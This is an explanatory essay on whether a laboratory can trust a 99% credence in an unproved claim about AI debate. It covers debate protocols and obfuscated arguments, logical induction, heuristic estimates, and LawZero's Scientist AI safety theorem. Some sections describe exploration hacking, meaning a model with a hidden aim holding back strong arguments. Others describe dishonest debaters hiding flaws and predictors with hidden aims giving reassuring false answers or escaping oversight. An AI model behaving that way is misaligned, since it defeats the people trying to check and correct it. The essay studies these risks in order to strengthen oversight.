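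A dishonest critic could beat a good argument in the same way, by taking a little off every probability. To prevent this, the honest author needs a stable argument. In the current version of the theorem, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), an argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance *ρε* of changing. Only completeness depends on stability. Without a stable argument, the critic can still defeat false claims, but the author may lose when telling the truth.

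The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may be wrong about a particular one. It describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the author commits to a strategy and the critic then finds the best response. The proof shows that a good response exists by constructing one, but the construction needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it. The bound on the computing power for that response grows as 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* sub-claims per level, which is a factor of about a billion when *q* is 10.

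The conditions on the questions are strict as well. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, the theorem guarantees that a fully trained author answers more than 95% of questions correctly only if stability fails on at most one question in 25,600 and the author is unable to answer some sub-claim on at most one in 25,600. Training might well succeed under weaker conditions, but the laboratory couldn't then cite the theorem as a guarantee.

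In a comment on the 2025 post, Beth Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. Her original worry was about how to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects everything unstable does not distinguish between them. It excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof whose steps must all be correct. In reply to another comment, Irving added that the critic must be able to draw on the same knowledge as the author. If the author is a stronger or very different model, it may be able to hide a flaw from the critic.

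The main theorem in an earlier preprint was false as written, because its definition of stability limited changes in the probability of each sub-claim given the others, when it should have limited changes in each sub-claim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, repaired it and became co-authors. Buhl and colleagues had this protocol in mind when they wrote their safety case. This failure differs from that of the 2018 theorem, which was true but relied on an assumption that did not fit. Experts believed the later theorem, but attempting a machine-checked proof would have exposed the error, because nobody can complete such a proof of a false theorem.

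### Limiting how much one lie can matter

In 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of questions. Suppose a claim rests on 60 earlier studies and counts as true if more than half of them are sound and support it. The author says 40 do. If the claim is false, at most 30 do, so the author is lying about at least 10 of the 40. A critic who picks one of the 40 at random has at least a 10/40 = 1/4 chance of picking a lie, even without knowing where the lies are.

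The number 4 in that chance is the sensitivity of the argument. To define it for rules other than majority voting, Li and colleagues use a quantity from complexity theory, fractional block sensitivity. Give each sub-claim *i* a weight *t<sub>i</sub>*, so that any set *B* of sub-claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

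$$\rho=\min\sum_i t_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad t_i\ge 0\ \text{ and }\ \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every such } B.$$

In the example, each of the 40 studies gets a weight *t<sub>i</sub>* of 1/10, since it takes 10 to overturn the majority, and the weights add up to *ρ* = 4. The critic picks sub-claim *i* with probability *t<sub>i</sub>*/*ρ*. If the conclusion is false, the author's lies form a set that overturns it, so their weights add up to at least 1, and the critic picks one of the lies with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

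Whether a study is sound may itself be too hard for a person to judge. The author then breaks that claim down in turn, and the critic samples again. With *d* levels, the debate ends on a lie that a person can recognise with a probability of at least *ρ*<sup>−*d*</sup>. For sensitivity 4 and three levels, that is 1/64 per run. The chance of catching a false claim at least once in *n* runs is at least

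$$1-\left(\tfrac{63}{64}\right)^n,$$

which reaches 99% at *n* = 293. Each run needs one human verdict, whereas the full tree would have 60<sup>3</sup> = 216,000 pieces to judge. The cost depends heavily on how large a majority the author claims, as the table shows for three levels with the same majority at each.

| Studies said to support the claim, out of 60 | Sensitivity | Minimum chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs for 99% |
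|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 2.25 | 8.8% | 51 |
| 45 | 3 | 3.7% | 123 |
| 40 | 4 | 1.6% | 293 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.46% | 993 |
| 31 | 31 | 0.003% | about 137,000 |

Li and colleagues give the example of a claim supported by 50 of 99 studies. One lie is enough to overturn it, so the critic would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding the lie. Their protocol forbids such arguments by setting a maximum sensitivity in advance, and an author whose argument exceeds it loses at once. Li and colleagues think this is a natural restriction where the judgements are fuzzy, since nobody should trust a conclusion that depends on 50 uncertain verdicts all being right.

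The guarantee is stronger than that of the prover-estimator protocol. It holds for each question separately, and honest play is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does. A critic who follows the rules doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false, only how they fit together. An honest author must still be able to answer every sub-claim and find a breakdown with low sensitivity.

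Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better. If every way of combining the sub-claims in a tree has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, then a protocol that can learn human verdicts only by asking for them must ask for at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> of them to be right with probability 1 − *ε*. With sensitivity 4, three levels and 99% reliability, the minimum is 63 verdicts, while their protocol uses 293. For the bare majority of 31 out of 60, the minimum is more than 29,000.

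This lower bound implies that any protocol that handles sensitive arguments efficiently must use something about human judgement beyond the answers themselves. Theorists have gained a great deal from examining the code of ordinary computer programs, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgement in this way. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the two debaters with a single debater whom the judge questions. But this method also requires either that the result survive errors in a small fraction of the judgements or that the judgements have a special algebraic structure.

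Mathematical proofs are too sensitive to error to qualify, because one false step ruins them. A proof with 1,000 steps has a sensitivity of 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use debate only for the fuzzier ones. That would suit the laboratory, whose overnight papers are likely to contain both kinds.

### What the theorems leave open

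A game in which honesty wins is useful only if training produces players who play it well. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters who have to learn from verdicts how the judge decides. They found that the standard goal for such debaters, to win as often as possible in the worst case, can fail badly.

In one example from Lechner and colleagues, the same yes-or-no question comes up every round. The author can make a strong argument, which always leads the judge to the right answer, or a weak one, which lets the critic's reply decide the verdict. The author picks its first answer and argument at random and changes them only after losing. A quarter of the time, it starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the critic's reply then favours the author, the author wins and repeats the wrong answer in every later round.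 This critic still counts as optimal by the standard measure, because every critic loses every round against a perfect author. When Lechner and colleagues instead scored the critic only on rounds it could have won, the expected number of mistakes fell from at least a quarter of all rounds to at most 1.5 in total.

In another example, even debaters with this better goal can be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. These are tiny games built to make a point, and a real model starts training with a lot of knowledge about how people judge. The examples show that a theorem about the best way to play can't, without more assumptions, support a conclusion about what debaters will learn, but they don't show that debate training will fail. In 2025 Buhl and colleagues could offer only weak evidence on this point, that fast methods exist for solving games small enough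 for every strategy to be listed.

Training can also stall if a model with a hidden aim avoids certain strong arguments, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, and wrote in May 2025 that they did not know how to rule it out. One test they propose is to freeze the author and keep training the critic. If the author's score hardly falls, that is some evidence that the author was not holding back.

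Human error is a separate problem, because in all these theorems the human verdict counts as the truth. Even random mistakes can lead the laboratory to reject correct papers. Suppose the laboratory runs the debate 293 times, rejects the paper if the author loses even once, and has judges who misjudge 1% of the final pieces, independently each time. A correct paper then survives all 293 runs with probability 0.99<sup>293</sup>, or about 5%. The laboratory could allow a few losses, but it would then need more runs to tell correct papers from incorrect ones. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found that the two sides' probabilities for the final pieces often differed very little. In two honest arguments they had partly worked out, the largest difference was between about 100% and 96%, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

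The judge's mistakes also do damage during training. Lechner and colleagues proved that for some classes of problem, *k* wrong verdicts can cause the learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d*, where *d* is the number of mistakes that the best learner would make with a perfect judge. In ordinary machine learning of this kind, the learner's error rate can fall to about the error rate of the feedback, but in debate it may never come close to that.

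Systematic errors are worse, because repetition does not average them out. If people tend to reject any sub-claim that sounds negative, a dishonest author can word sub-claims to exploit that. Replying to a comment about this kind of bias, Irving said that it can break the slow procedure itself, even before debate is involved. His example, which is close to the laboratory's own situation, was that many organisations plan to use such schemes for automated safety research, and people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. The laboratory could measure how often judges are wrong by running trial debates on mathematical questions with known answers, though the results may not carry over to questions whose answers are unknown. In practice a model imitating people would do much of the judging, so the laboratory would need evidence that the model represents their judgments accurately.

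Finally, nobody knows how many real questions have stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for this part of their safety case blank. In their 2025 post, before the correction to the theorem, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported that a stable version of an argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports each of its basic claims. That is encouraging for questions that many separate studies address. But a judge would have to know that the evidence is independent, which it isn't if, for example, ten experiments share the same faulty code. Judgements of research taste, such as which experiment to run next, may be the hardest case, because an experienced researcher often can't break them down into reasons.

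### The laboratory's claim, stated exactly

If the laboratory uses the protocol of Li and colleagues as published, safety doesn't depend on an unproved mathematical claim. The protocol has been proved sound, provided that the human verdicts are right and the sub-claims settle the main claim. But when a question has no stable argument, the honest author loses and the laboratory rejects a good paper.

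If that happens often, the staff will want to drop the limit on sensitivity. Soundness then depends on a claim that nobody has proved, which might read: "For every question in class *C*, whenever the author's argument contains a false sub-claim, a critic with about as much computing power as the author can find it." Once somebody has defined *C* precisely, this is a mathematical statement that is either true or false. The example of the two huge primes shows that the claim fails for some classes, if factoring is as hard as it seems. The lower bound of Li and colleagues shows that the claim can hold for highly sensitive arguments only where the critic can work out the human verdicts without asking for them. A model that has learned a lot about a subject may be able to do this, and Barnes names it as one of the two broad hopes for overcoming obfuscated arguments.

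The 99% in the laboratory's example is a credence in this statement alone. Even a proof of the statement would not show whether tomorrow's question belongs to *C*, or resolve the doubts about training and judges.

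## Forming a credence in an unproved claim

Ordinary probability theory does not allow the laboratory's credence of 99%. It requires that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic, so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be just as certain of the digit. If it is false, they must give it a probability of zero. The same applies to any statement that someone could in principle prove or refute, so a credence of 99% breaks the rules whether the laboratory's claim is true or false.

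Yet people often have to act on a mathematical claim before anyone has proved or disproved it. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that someone who fully obeyed the theory would have to compute a remote digit of π before betting on it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up Savage's remark the same year, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, and proposed a less demanding theory.

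The best-known argument for the rule is about betting. Suppose a mathematician has a credence of 90% in a statement that is in fact a theorem. She should be happy to sell, for 91 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A theorem is true in every logically possible world, so she is certain to lose 9 cents, which is supposed to show that her credence is irrational. Hacking replied that the argument covers too few worlds. Pettigrew develops this reply in *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020). He calls a world personally possible for someone who has not yet ruled it out by observation or thought, and he counts a bet as irrational only if another choice is better in all of those worlds. Until the mathematician proves the statement, she has not ruled out a world in which it is false, and in that world she keeps the 91 cents. A proof rules that world out, just as an observation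 rules out the worlds that conflict with it.

Hacking's answer permits a credence of 99% but does little to show that 99% is the right number. Someone who knows that two statements contradict each other cannot give each 60%, but the laboratory's experts could give their claim 99% or 5% without breaking any rule. Pettigrew adds that people deserve criticism for their ignorance when further thought would have been worth the effort, but they still need to know how confident to be in the meantime.

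### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues get a stricter standard by treating credences as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 99% is a price of 99 cents. Each day a slow process proves a few more theorems, the reasoner posts new prices, and traders buy and sell. A trader is any strategy that a computer can work out reasonably quickly. The prices meet the *logical induction criterion* if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

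For example, suppose the price of "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" stayed at 30 cents for every large *n*. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sold one share of each statement would gain 20 cents a share on average, and the total profit would grow without limit. To prevent this, the prices must settle at about 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. They can settle there long before anyone has computed the digits.

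A market that paid out only when somebody found a proof would measure the chance that a statement will be proved rather than the chance that it is true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how logical induction avoids this. Logical induction values a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false to the statements that is consistent with what the slow process has proved so far. A statement that nobody will ever prove or refute can therefore have a sensible price, which matters to the laboratory because its claim may be one of these.

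The 2016 paper gives an algorithm that meets the criterion. It combines all the traders into one and sets prices at which the combined trader has no reason to trade. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these prices become consistent in the limit, come to reflect patterns among statements before the slow process can prove those statements, and are calibrated in the long run.

None of this guarantees anything about the price on a particular day. If someone replaced the first million days of prices with nonsense, the sequence would still meet the criterion, because a trader can make only a finite profit in a million days. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The laboratory has to decide this year, so it can't get its credence from logical induction, though it can use it as a description of good reasoning.

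The paper also reports that no method a computer can carry out, even approximately, can have consistent beliefs in the limit and also become certain of every true statement of the form "every *x* has this property" as it sees more and more cases.

### Estimates from heuristic arguments

A logical inductor learns from past results which traders to trust, and it would not raise its probability for a conjecture just because it was shown a good argument. Mathematicians do become more confident when they see one. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to say what makes such arguments good.

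Christiano and colleagues' main example is the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. A number near *x* is prime with probability about 1/ln *x*. If nothing is known about how two events are related, the natural guess for the probability of both is the product of their probabilities, which the paper calls the presumption of independence. Under this presumption, *x* and *x* + 2 are both prime with probability about 1/ln<sup>2</sup> *x*, and summing this over every *x* below a million gives a prediction of about 6,250 pairs.

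The two events are not quite independent, though. Two unrelated numbers are both odd with probability 1/4, but *x* and *x* + 2 are both odd with probability 1/2, which doubles the estimate. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 4/9, but for *x* and *x* + 2 the probability is only 1/3, or three-quarters as much. Every larger prime gives a similar correction, and together they multiply the estimate by

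$$2\times\tfrac{3}{4}\times\tfrac{15}{16}\times\tfrac{35}{36}\times\cdots\approx 1.32.$$

The corrected prediction is about 8,250 pairs, and the true number is 8,169. The predicted total grows without bound as *x* increases, so the method gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1.

The same method, applied to *x* and *x* + 1 without corrections, again predicts about 6,250 prime pairs below a million and infinitely many in total. But there is exactly one pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The correction factor for the prime 2 is zero, and anyone who omitted it would assign probability 1 to the false claim that there are infinitely many such pairs.

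Christiano and colleagues conclude that a heuristic estimate accounts for only some of the doubt about an unproved claim. It allows for chance, such as an unusual shortage of primes in some range, but not for the possibility that someone will notice a relation that everybody has missed. A heuristic probability of 99.99% is therefore not a credence of 99.99%. To form a credence, experts must also estimate how likely they are to have missed something, which they can learn only from how similar arguments have turned out.

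The method also works for many questions that don't involve primes. For example, it can estimate the probability that some 256-bit input to SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits, gives an output of all zeros. If each of the 2<sup>256</sup> possible inputs has an independent 1 in 2<sup>256</sup> chance of doing so, the probability that at least one does is about 63%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions similar estimates for logic problems and for patterns in Conway's Game of Life. Christiano and colleagues guessed that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures on Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously.

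In "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu say they would like a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns a best guess, as a proof-checker takes a proof and returns a verdict. They list six properties it should have. For example, its guess for a sum should equal the sum of its guesses for the parts, and it should ignore irrelevant arguments. At the time, they knew of no program with all six.

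Valid arguments could mislead even an ideal program. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are each either +1 or −1, and nobody knows which, so the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that *A* is +1 raises the guess to 1. If *B* and *C* are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a correct proof has made the guess worse. Christiano and colleagues add that someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find them. The laboratory should therefore ask who chose the arguments behind its 99%, especially if an AI did.

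The laboratory's claim also covers *every* argument that an author might construct, which makes a heuristic estimate risky. Suppose there are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible arguments, and each has a 1 in 2<sup>100</sup> chance of hiding a false sub-claim from the critic. Random tests would almost certainly find no exceptions, but the expected number is 2<sup>900</sup>, and a dishonest author needs only one of them to fool the critic.

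### Other evidence and when it misleads

How much checking cases should raise a credence depends on where any exceptions would be. Suppose someone starts with a 50% credence in a claim about whole numbers and thinks that the smallest exception, if there is one, is equally likely to have any number of digits from 1 to 1,000. Checking every number of up to 18 digits then raises the credence only to about 50.5%. Checking cases supports Goldbach's conjecture much more strongly. Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, and heuristic estimates suggest that an even number of that size is the sum of two primes in more than a quadrillion ways. The number of ways tends to grow, so an exception would probably have been small enough for the computers to find.

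Checked cases can mislead when the only exceptions are too far out for anyone to check. For example, *n*<sup>17</sup> + 9 and (*n* + 1)<sup>17</sup> + 9 have no common factor for any *n* that a search counting up from 1 could reach, because the first exception has 52 digits. In the laboratory's case, ordinary debates are easy to check, but the exceptions may be arguments that only a very capable author could construct.

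Mathematicians also use random models, in which they replace a complicated set with a random one of the same density and ask whether the conjecture would hold for the random set. Christiano and colleagues cite Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam's work on Fermat's last theorem, which states that no two positive *n*th powers add up to another if *n* is greater than 2. Erdős and Ulam replaced the powers with random numbers of similar density and showed that the corresponding statement was almost certainly true.

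Such a model gives wrong answers when the real set has structure that the random one lacks. If *x* and *y* are positive integers around *N*, there are about *N*<sup>2</sup> pairs, and the sum of their cubes has roughly a 1/*N*<sup>2</sup> chance of being a cube. So each doubling of *N* should add about the same expected number of solutions, which implies infinitely many in total. There are actually none, because of algebraic relations that the estimate leaves out. Mathematicians still rely on informal judgement to decide which questions they can use a random model for.

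A failed attempt to refute a claim counts for as much as the attempt's chance of success. If a search would find a counterexample with probability *s* whenever one exists, then a fruitless search changes a credence of *p* to

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-s)}.$$

If the prior credence *p* is 90% and *s* is the chance that a search would find a counterexample if the claim were false, a search that finds none raises the credence to about 99% when *s* is 90%, but only to about 91% when *s* is 10%. People can easily overestimate *s*. Ten thousand copies of the same model may try the same ideas and miss the same counterexample, so their failure to find one is much weaker evidence than the failure of ten thousand independent searches. When few people have studied a claim, as is true of most claims about debate, the lack of a refutation may mean only that nobody has looked very hard.

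Finally, a claim gains support when one of its consequences turns out to be true. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, a consequence of the twin prime conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues asked how much this should raise their credence in the conjecture. In the simplest case, the new credence is the old one divided by the prior credence in the consequence. Someone who gave 50% to the conjecture and 95% to Zhang's result before the proof should go up to only about 53%. If they had given Zhang's result 60%, they should go up to about 83%. The number of confirmed consequences is therefore a poor measure of support if everyone expected them to hold anyway. The laboratory would learn more from confirming a surprising prediction about debates.

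### A test with a proven error rate

The experts can't say exactly how often any of this evidence misleads, but a theorem gives the answer for one kind of mathematical evidence, the result of a Miller–Rabin test. The test checks whether a number is prime without looking for its factors, and cryptographic software usually uses it to find the primes it needs, which are hundreds of digits long.

To test an odd number *n*, the software writes *n* − 1 as 2<sup>*s*</sup>*d* with *d* odd and picks a random number *a* below *n*. It divides *a<sup>d</sup>*, *a*<sup>2*d*</sup>, *a*<sup>4*d*</sup> and so on up to *a*<sup>*n*−1</sup> by *n* and keeps the remainders. If *n* is prime, the last remainder is 1, and either all the remainders are 1 or the one just before the first 1 is *n* − 1. Any other pattern proves that *n* is not prime. With *n* = 561 and *a* = 2, the remainders are 263, 166, 67, 1 and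 1. The remainder before the first 1 is 67, not 560, so 561 is not prime.

In 1980 Michael Rabin proved that if *n* is not prime, at most a quarter of the possible values of *a* fail to show that it is composite. A composite number therefore passes twenty independent rounds with a probability of at most (1/4)<sup>20</sup>, about one in a trillion. The probability that a number which has passed is composite also depends on how common primes are. About one in 355 odd numbers of around 1,024 bits is prime, so if the software chooses such a number at random and it passes twenty rounds, the probability that it is composite is at most about one in three billion.

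No comparable theorem supports the laboratory's 99% credence. If a theorem showed that a random trial debate exposes a false claim about debate at least a quarter of the time, twenty successful trials would be excellent evidence. Without such a theorem, the experts are guessing how informative each trial is.

Rabin's theorem also requires *a* to be chosen at random. In 1995 François Arnault constructed a 397-digit composite number that passes the test for every prime value of *a* below 307. Software that used only those values would accept his number as prime. In debate too, an opponent who can predict the tests can prepare for them.

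Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence can give mathematical knowledge. Don Fallis, in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997), argued that mathematicians have no good reason to reject it in principle. They accept long proofs that may well contain mistakes, and the Miller–Rabin test can have a lower chance of error. Alexander Paseau, in *Knowledge of Mathematics without Proof* (2015), challenged the usual view that a mathematical statement remains unknown without a proof, however strong the other evidence.

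Kenny Easwaran's *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) defended mathematicians' preference for proof. An expert can be convinced by reading a proof, whoever wrote it. A list of twenty passed rounds convinces only a reader who trusts that the author chose the values of *a* at random and did not leave out failures. Readers can rerun the test, but then they are relying on new evidence instead of the author's.

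Easwaran's distinction matters here because the laboratory's evidence may come from an AI that chose which cases to report. It matters even though the laboratory doesn't need to settle what counts as knowledge.

### Asking an AI predictor

Scientist AI, a predictor from Bengio and colleagues at the non-profit LawZero, is an attempt to build an AI whose credences people can trust. Most of its training data would have the form "this person claimed *X*", which establishes only that somebody made the claim. The plain form "*X*" is for direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements, and for hypotheses whose truth the predictor has to estimate. Whenever the predictor learns from a claim, it must also estimate whether the claim is true. The laboratory could then ask whether its statement about debate is true, rather than what experts would say about it.

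For a hard conjecture, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The predictor gives a probability to each, and the answer is an average over the ways the steps could turn out. Suppose the sketch depends on one lemma. The predictor gives the lemma 90%, and it gives the conjecture 99% if the lemma is true and 60% if it is false. The answer is then

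$$0.9\times 0.99+0.1\times 0.6=95.1\%.$$

The system can average over several sketches and show them to the user. Here the user would see that most of the doubt is about the lemma, so proving the lemma alone would raise the probability to 99%.

The training aims to make the predictor match an ideal reasoner who has seen all the data and drawn every conclusion from them. That reasoner gives 100% to anything that follows from the data and 0% to anything the data refute. So if the laboratory's claim has a proof or a refutation, the ideal answer is 100% or 0%, and the predictor gives 99% only because its computing power is limited. Bengio and colleagues accept this and leave measuring this kind of uncertainty to future work. But the laboratory needs that measurement to know how often such answers of 99% are wrong.

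One argument is that, with enough training, the predictor will rarely be nearly certain where the ideal reasoner is not. This assumes that the predictor's answers converge on the ideal reasoner's for most of the questions people ask. Even then, it would only limit how often the predictor is overconfident across questions in general, so the predictor could still be confidently wrong about the unproved claim at issue.

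In an earlier essay, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio wrote that the most dangerous error is for the network to miss a plausible hypothesis. Sampling more ideas from the same network would not reveal the hypothesis, because the network gives it almost no probability. In the laboratory's case, the hypothesis that the predictor misses could be a way of hiding flaws. Bengio proposed making the search for hypotheses more exploratory and including every theory that people have written down, so that the AI would miss only what people also miss. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the system would also estimate how reliable its answers are, so that it could decline questions on which it is unreliable.

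### The theorem about dangerous predictors

A predictor might also give false answers because it has a hidden aim. Theorem 5.26 in the 2026 paper gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces such a predictor. The designers specify a harmful event, such as the system's escape from human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if using it would raise the probability of that event by more than a set amount, even with a safeguard that withholds risky answers.

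Training starts from a random network and involves further random choices, so it could produce many different predictors. Bengio and colleagues sort these into narrow bands according to how far their answers are, overall, from those of the ideal reasoner. They write *R*<sub>shell</sub> for the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> for an upper limit on how many times training can multiply that share. The theorem is that at every step of training,

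$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors is at most *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>. The overall probability is a weighted average of these shares, so it is also at most *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>.

The bound is useful only if the product of the two numbers is small. If one predictor in a trillion is dangerous at the start and training multiplies that by at most 1,000, the bound is one in a billion. If one in 1,000 is dangerous and training can multiply that by 1,000, the bound is 100%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly.

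They argue that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the harm requires it to approve 100 bad replies to each of 100 users. If each error has a 1% probability and the errors are independent, the probability of all 10,000 is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

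This is the same kind of heuristic estimate as the one for primes, and it has the same weakness. A single cause could produce all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 100 underestimated this whole kind of harm, the probability would be about 1%, however many replies were involved. The paper's appendix includes a similar caveat, that dangerous predictors may not be rare if training hardly penalises the errors that make them dangerous.

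The argument that *C*<sub>bad</sub> is small depends on how the predictor is trained. Most current models learn partly from rewards for the effects of their answers, which can teach them to steer people. LawZero would train the predictor only to explain a fixed set of data, and would never choose between versions by what happened after their release. Training could then favour dangerous predictors only by accident. But such accidents are possible, and the theorem assumes a limit on them.

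The paper excludes several dangers:

- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- deliberate misuse by people
- questions designed to trick the predictor
- training data that someone has selected to cause harm
- agents built on top of the predictor, and several predictors that interact

The first exclusion matters most to the laboratory. The theorem covers harms that would take many coordinated errors, or very large ones, from a predictor with a hidden aim. But the laboratory could rely on a false claim because of one honest mistake about a hard piece of mathematics. So even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem does not show that the 99% is well judged.

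### Trusting the credence

The laboratory asked a predictor whether to rely on an unproved claim about debate. It now has to decide whether to rely on the predictor, whose safety depends on unproved claims about training. Asking the same predictor how likely those claims are would be circular, because a predictor with a hidden aim could give a reassuring answer to that question too.

Bengio and colleagues do not claim that the theorem solves this problem. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee. For readers who doubt the limit on *C*<sub>bad</sub>, the paper offers a simpler result. If the predictor's answers converge on those of the ideal reasoner, and the safeguard would be adequate with the ideal answers, then the system becomes safe in the limit. Like logical induction,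 this result gives no guarantee for any particular date.

The proposal also includes experiments in which researchers could train many predictors from different random starts and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare. Finding none would not prove the claim, but it would support it more strongly the better the search's chance of detecting dangerous predictors if they were common.

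Critics have questioned the idea of a predictor without aims. The LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* drew the objection that predictors are just models fitted to past observations. The reply was that the best-fitting model may itself pursue goals, because goal-directed reasoning works on so many kinds of problem. If so, training for accuracy could favour dangerous predictors even if it never rewards the effects of their answers, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> could be large. Bengio and colleagues answer that even a goal-directed predictor would need a rare pattern of errors to cause serious harm. That supports a small *R*<sub>shell</sub>, but it does not limit how much training could favour the few predictors with that pattern.

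*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system cannot learn what causes what without acting on the world. It also says that a harmless predictor could still give dangerous advice, such as a plan for curing cancer that involves building an agent. Bengio and colleagues would let separate, audited software run experiments and pass the results to the predictor. The objection about causes matters little for the laboratory's question, because learning whether a mathematical statement is true requires only reasoning and computation.

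The circle is not a reason to ignore the predictor. The laboratory can judge the claims about training on other evidence, and then reduce the predictor's 99% to allow for its remaining doubts. Suppose it is 95% sure that the predictor is honest and well calibrated, and would otherwise give the claim about debate 70%. Its credence should then be

$$0.95\times 0.99+0.05\times 0.70\approx 97.6\%.$$

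The chance that the claim is false has risen from 1% to 2.4%, and most of it now comes from doubt about the predictor. The laboratory can reduce that part by asking for results it can check without trusting the predictor, such as a counterexample to a weaker version of the claim or a machine-checked proof of one of the lemmas.

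## Checking credences against the record of conjectures

The laboratory can check whether 99% is a reasonable credence only by looking at how often claims that people believed about as strongly have turned out to be true. A forecaster writes down a credence for each of many unproved statements. Once mathematicians have proved or refuted them, a tester groups the statements by credence and counts how many in each group were true. The forecaster must commit to the credences in advance, because people who know an answer easily persuade themselves that they expected it. The tester should also replace about half of the statements with their negations. Otherwise, a forecaster who knows that, say, 80% of published conjectures turn out true could answer 80% every time and look perfectly calibrated without judging any of them.

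### How many settled claims are enough

Suppose a forecaster gave 99% to each of *n* independent claims, and all of them turned out true. If the forecaster is wrong about such claims at a rate *e*, the chance of a spotless record is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *e* that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-e)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad e\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

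A forecaster needs about 300 settled claims without an error to support a credence of 99%, about 3,000 for 99.9% and about 30,000 for 99.99%. A single error raises the upper bound on the error rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of settled claims, so the forecaster would then need about 470 claims to support 99%.

Even a good forecaster will often fail this test. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who is 99% confident in each of 300 claims has only a 5% chance of getting them all right. One who is wrong 0.1% of the time has a 74% chance. The claims must also be independent. If 3,000 claims come in groups of ten that are either all true or all false, they count as only 300.

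Mathematicians rarely write down credences, so most of the evidence about what they believed comes from what they said and whether they spent their time looking for proofs or counterexamples.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He showed that a suitably scaled square grid has at least *n*<sup>1 + *c*/log log *n*</sup> such pairs for some constant *c*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for every fixed *ε* above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*<sup>1 + *ε*</sup> once *n* is large enough. On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture.

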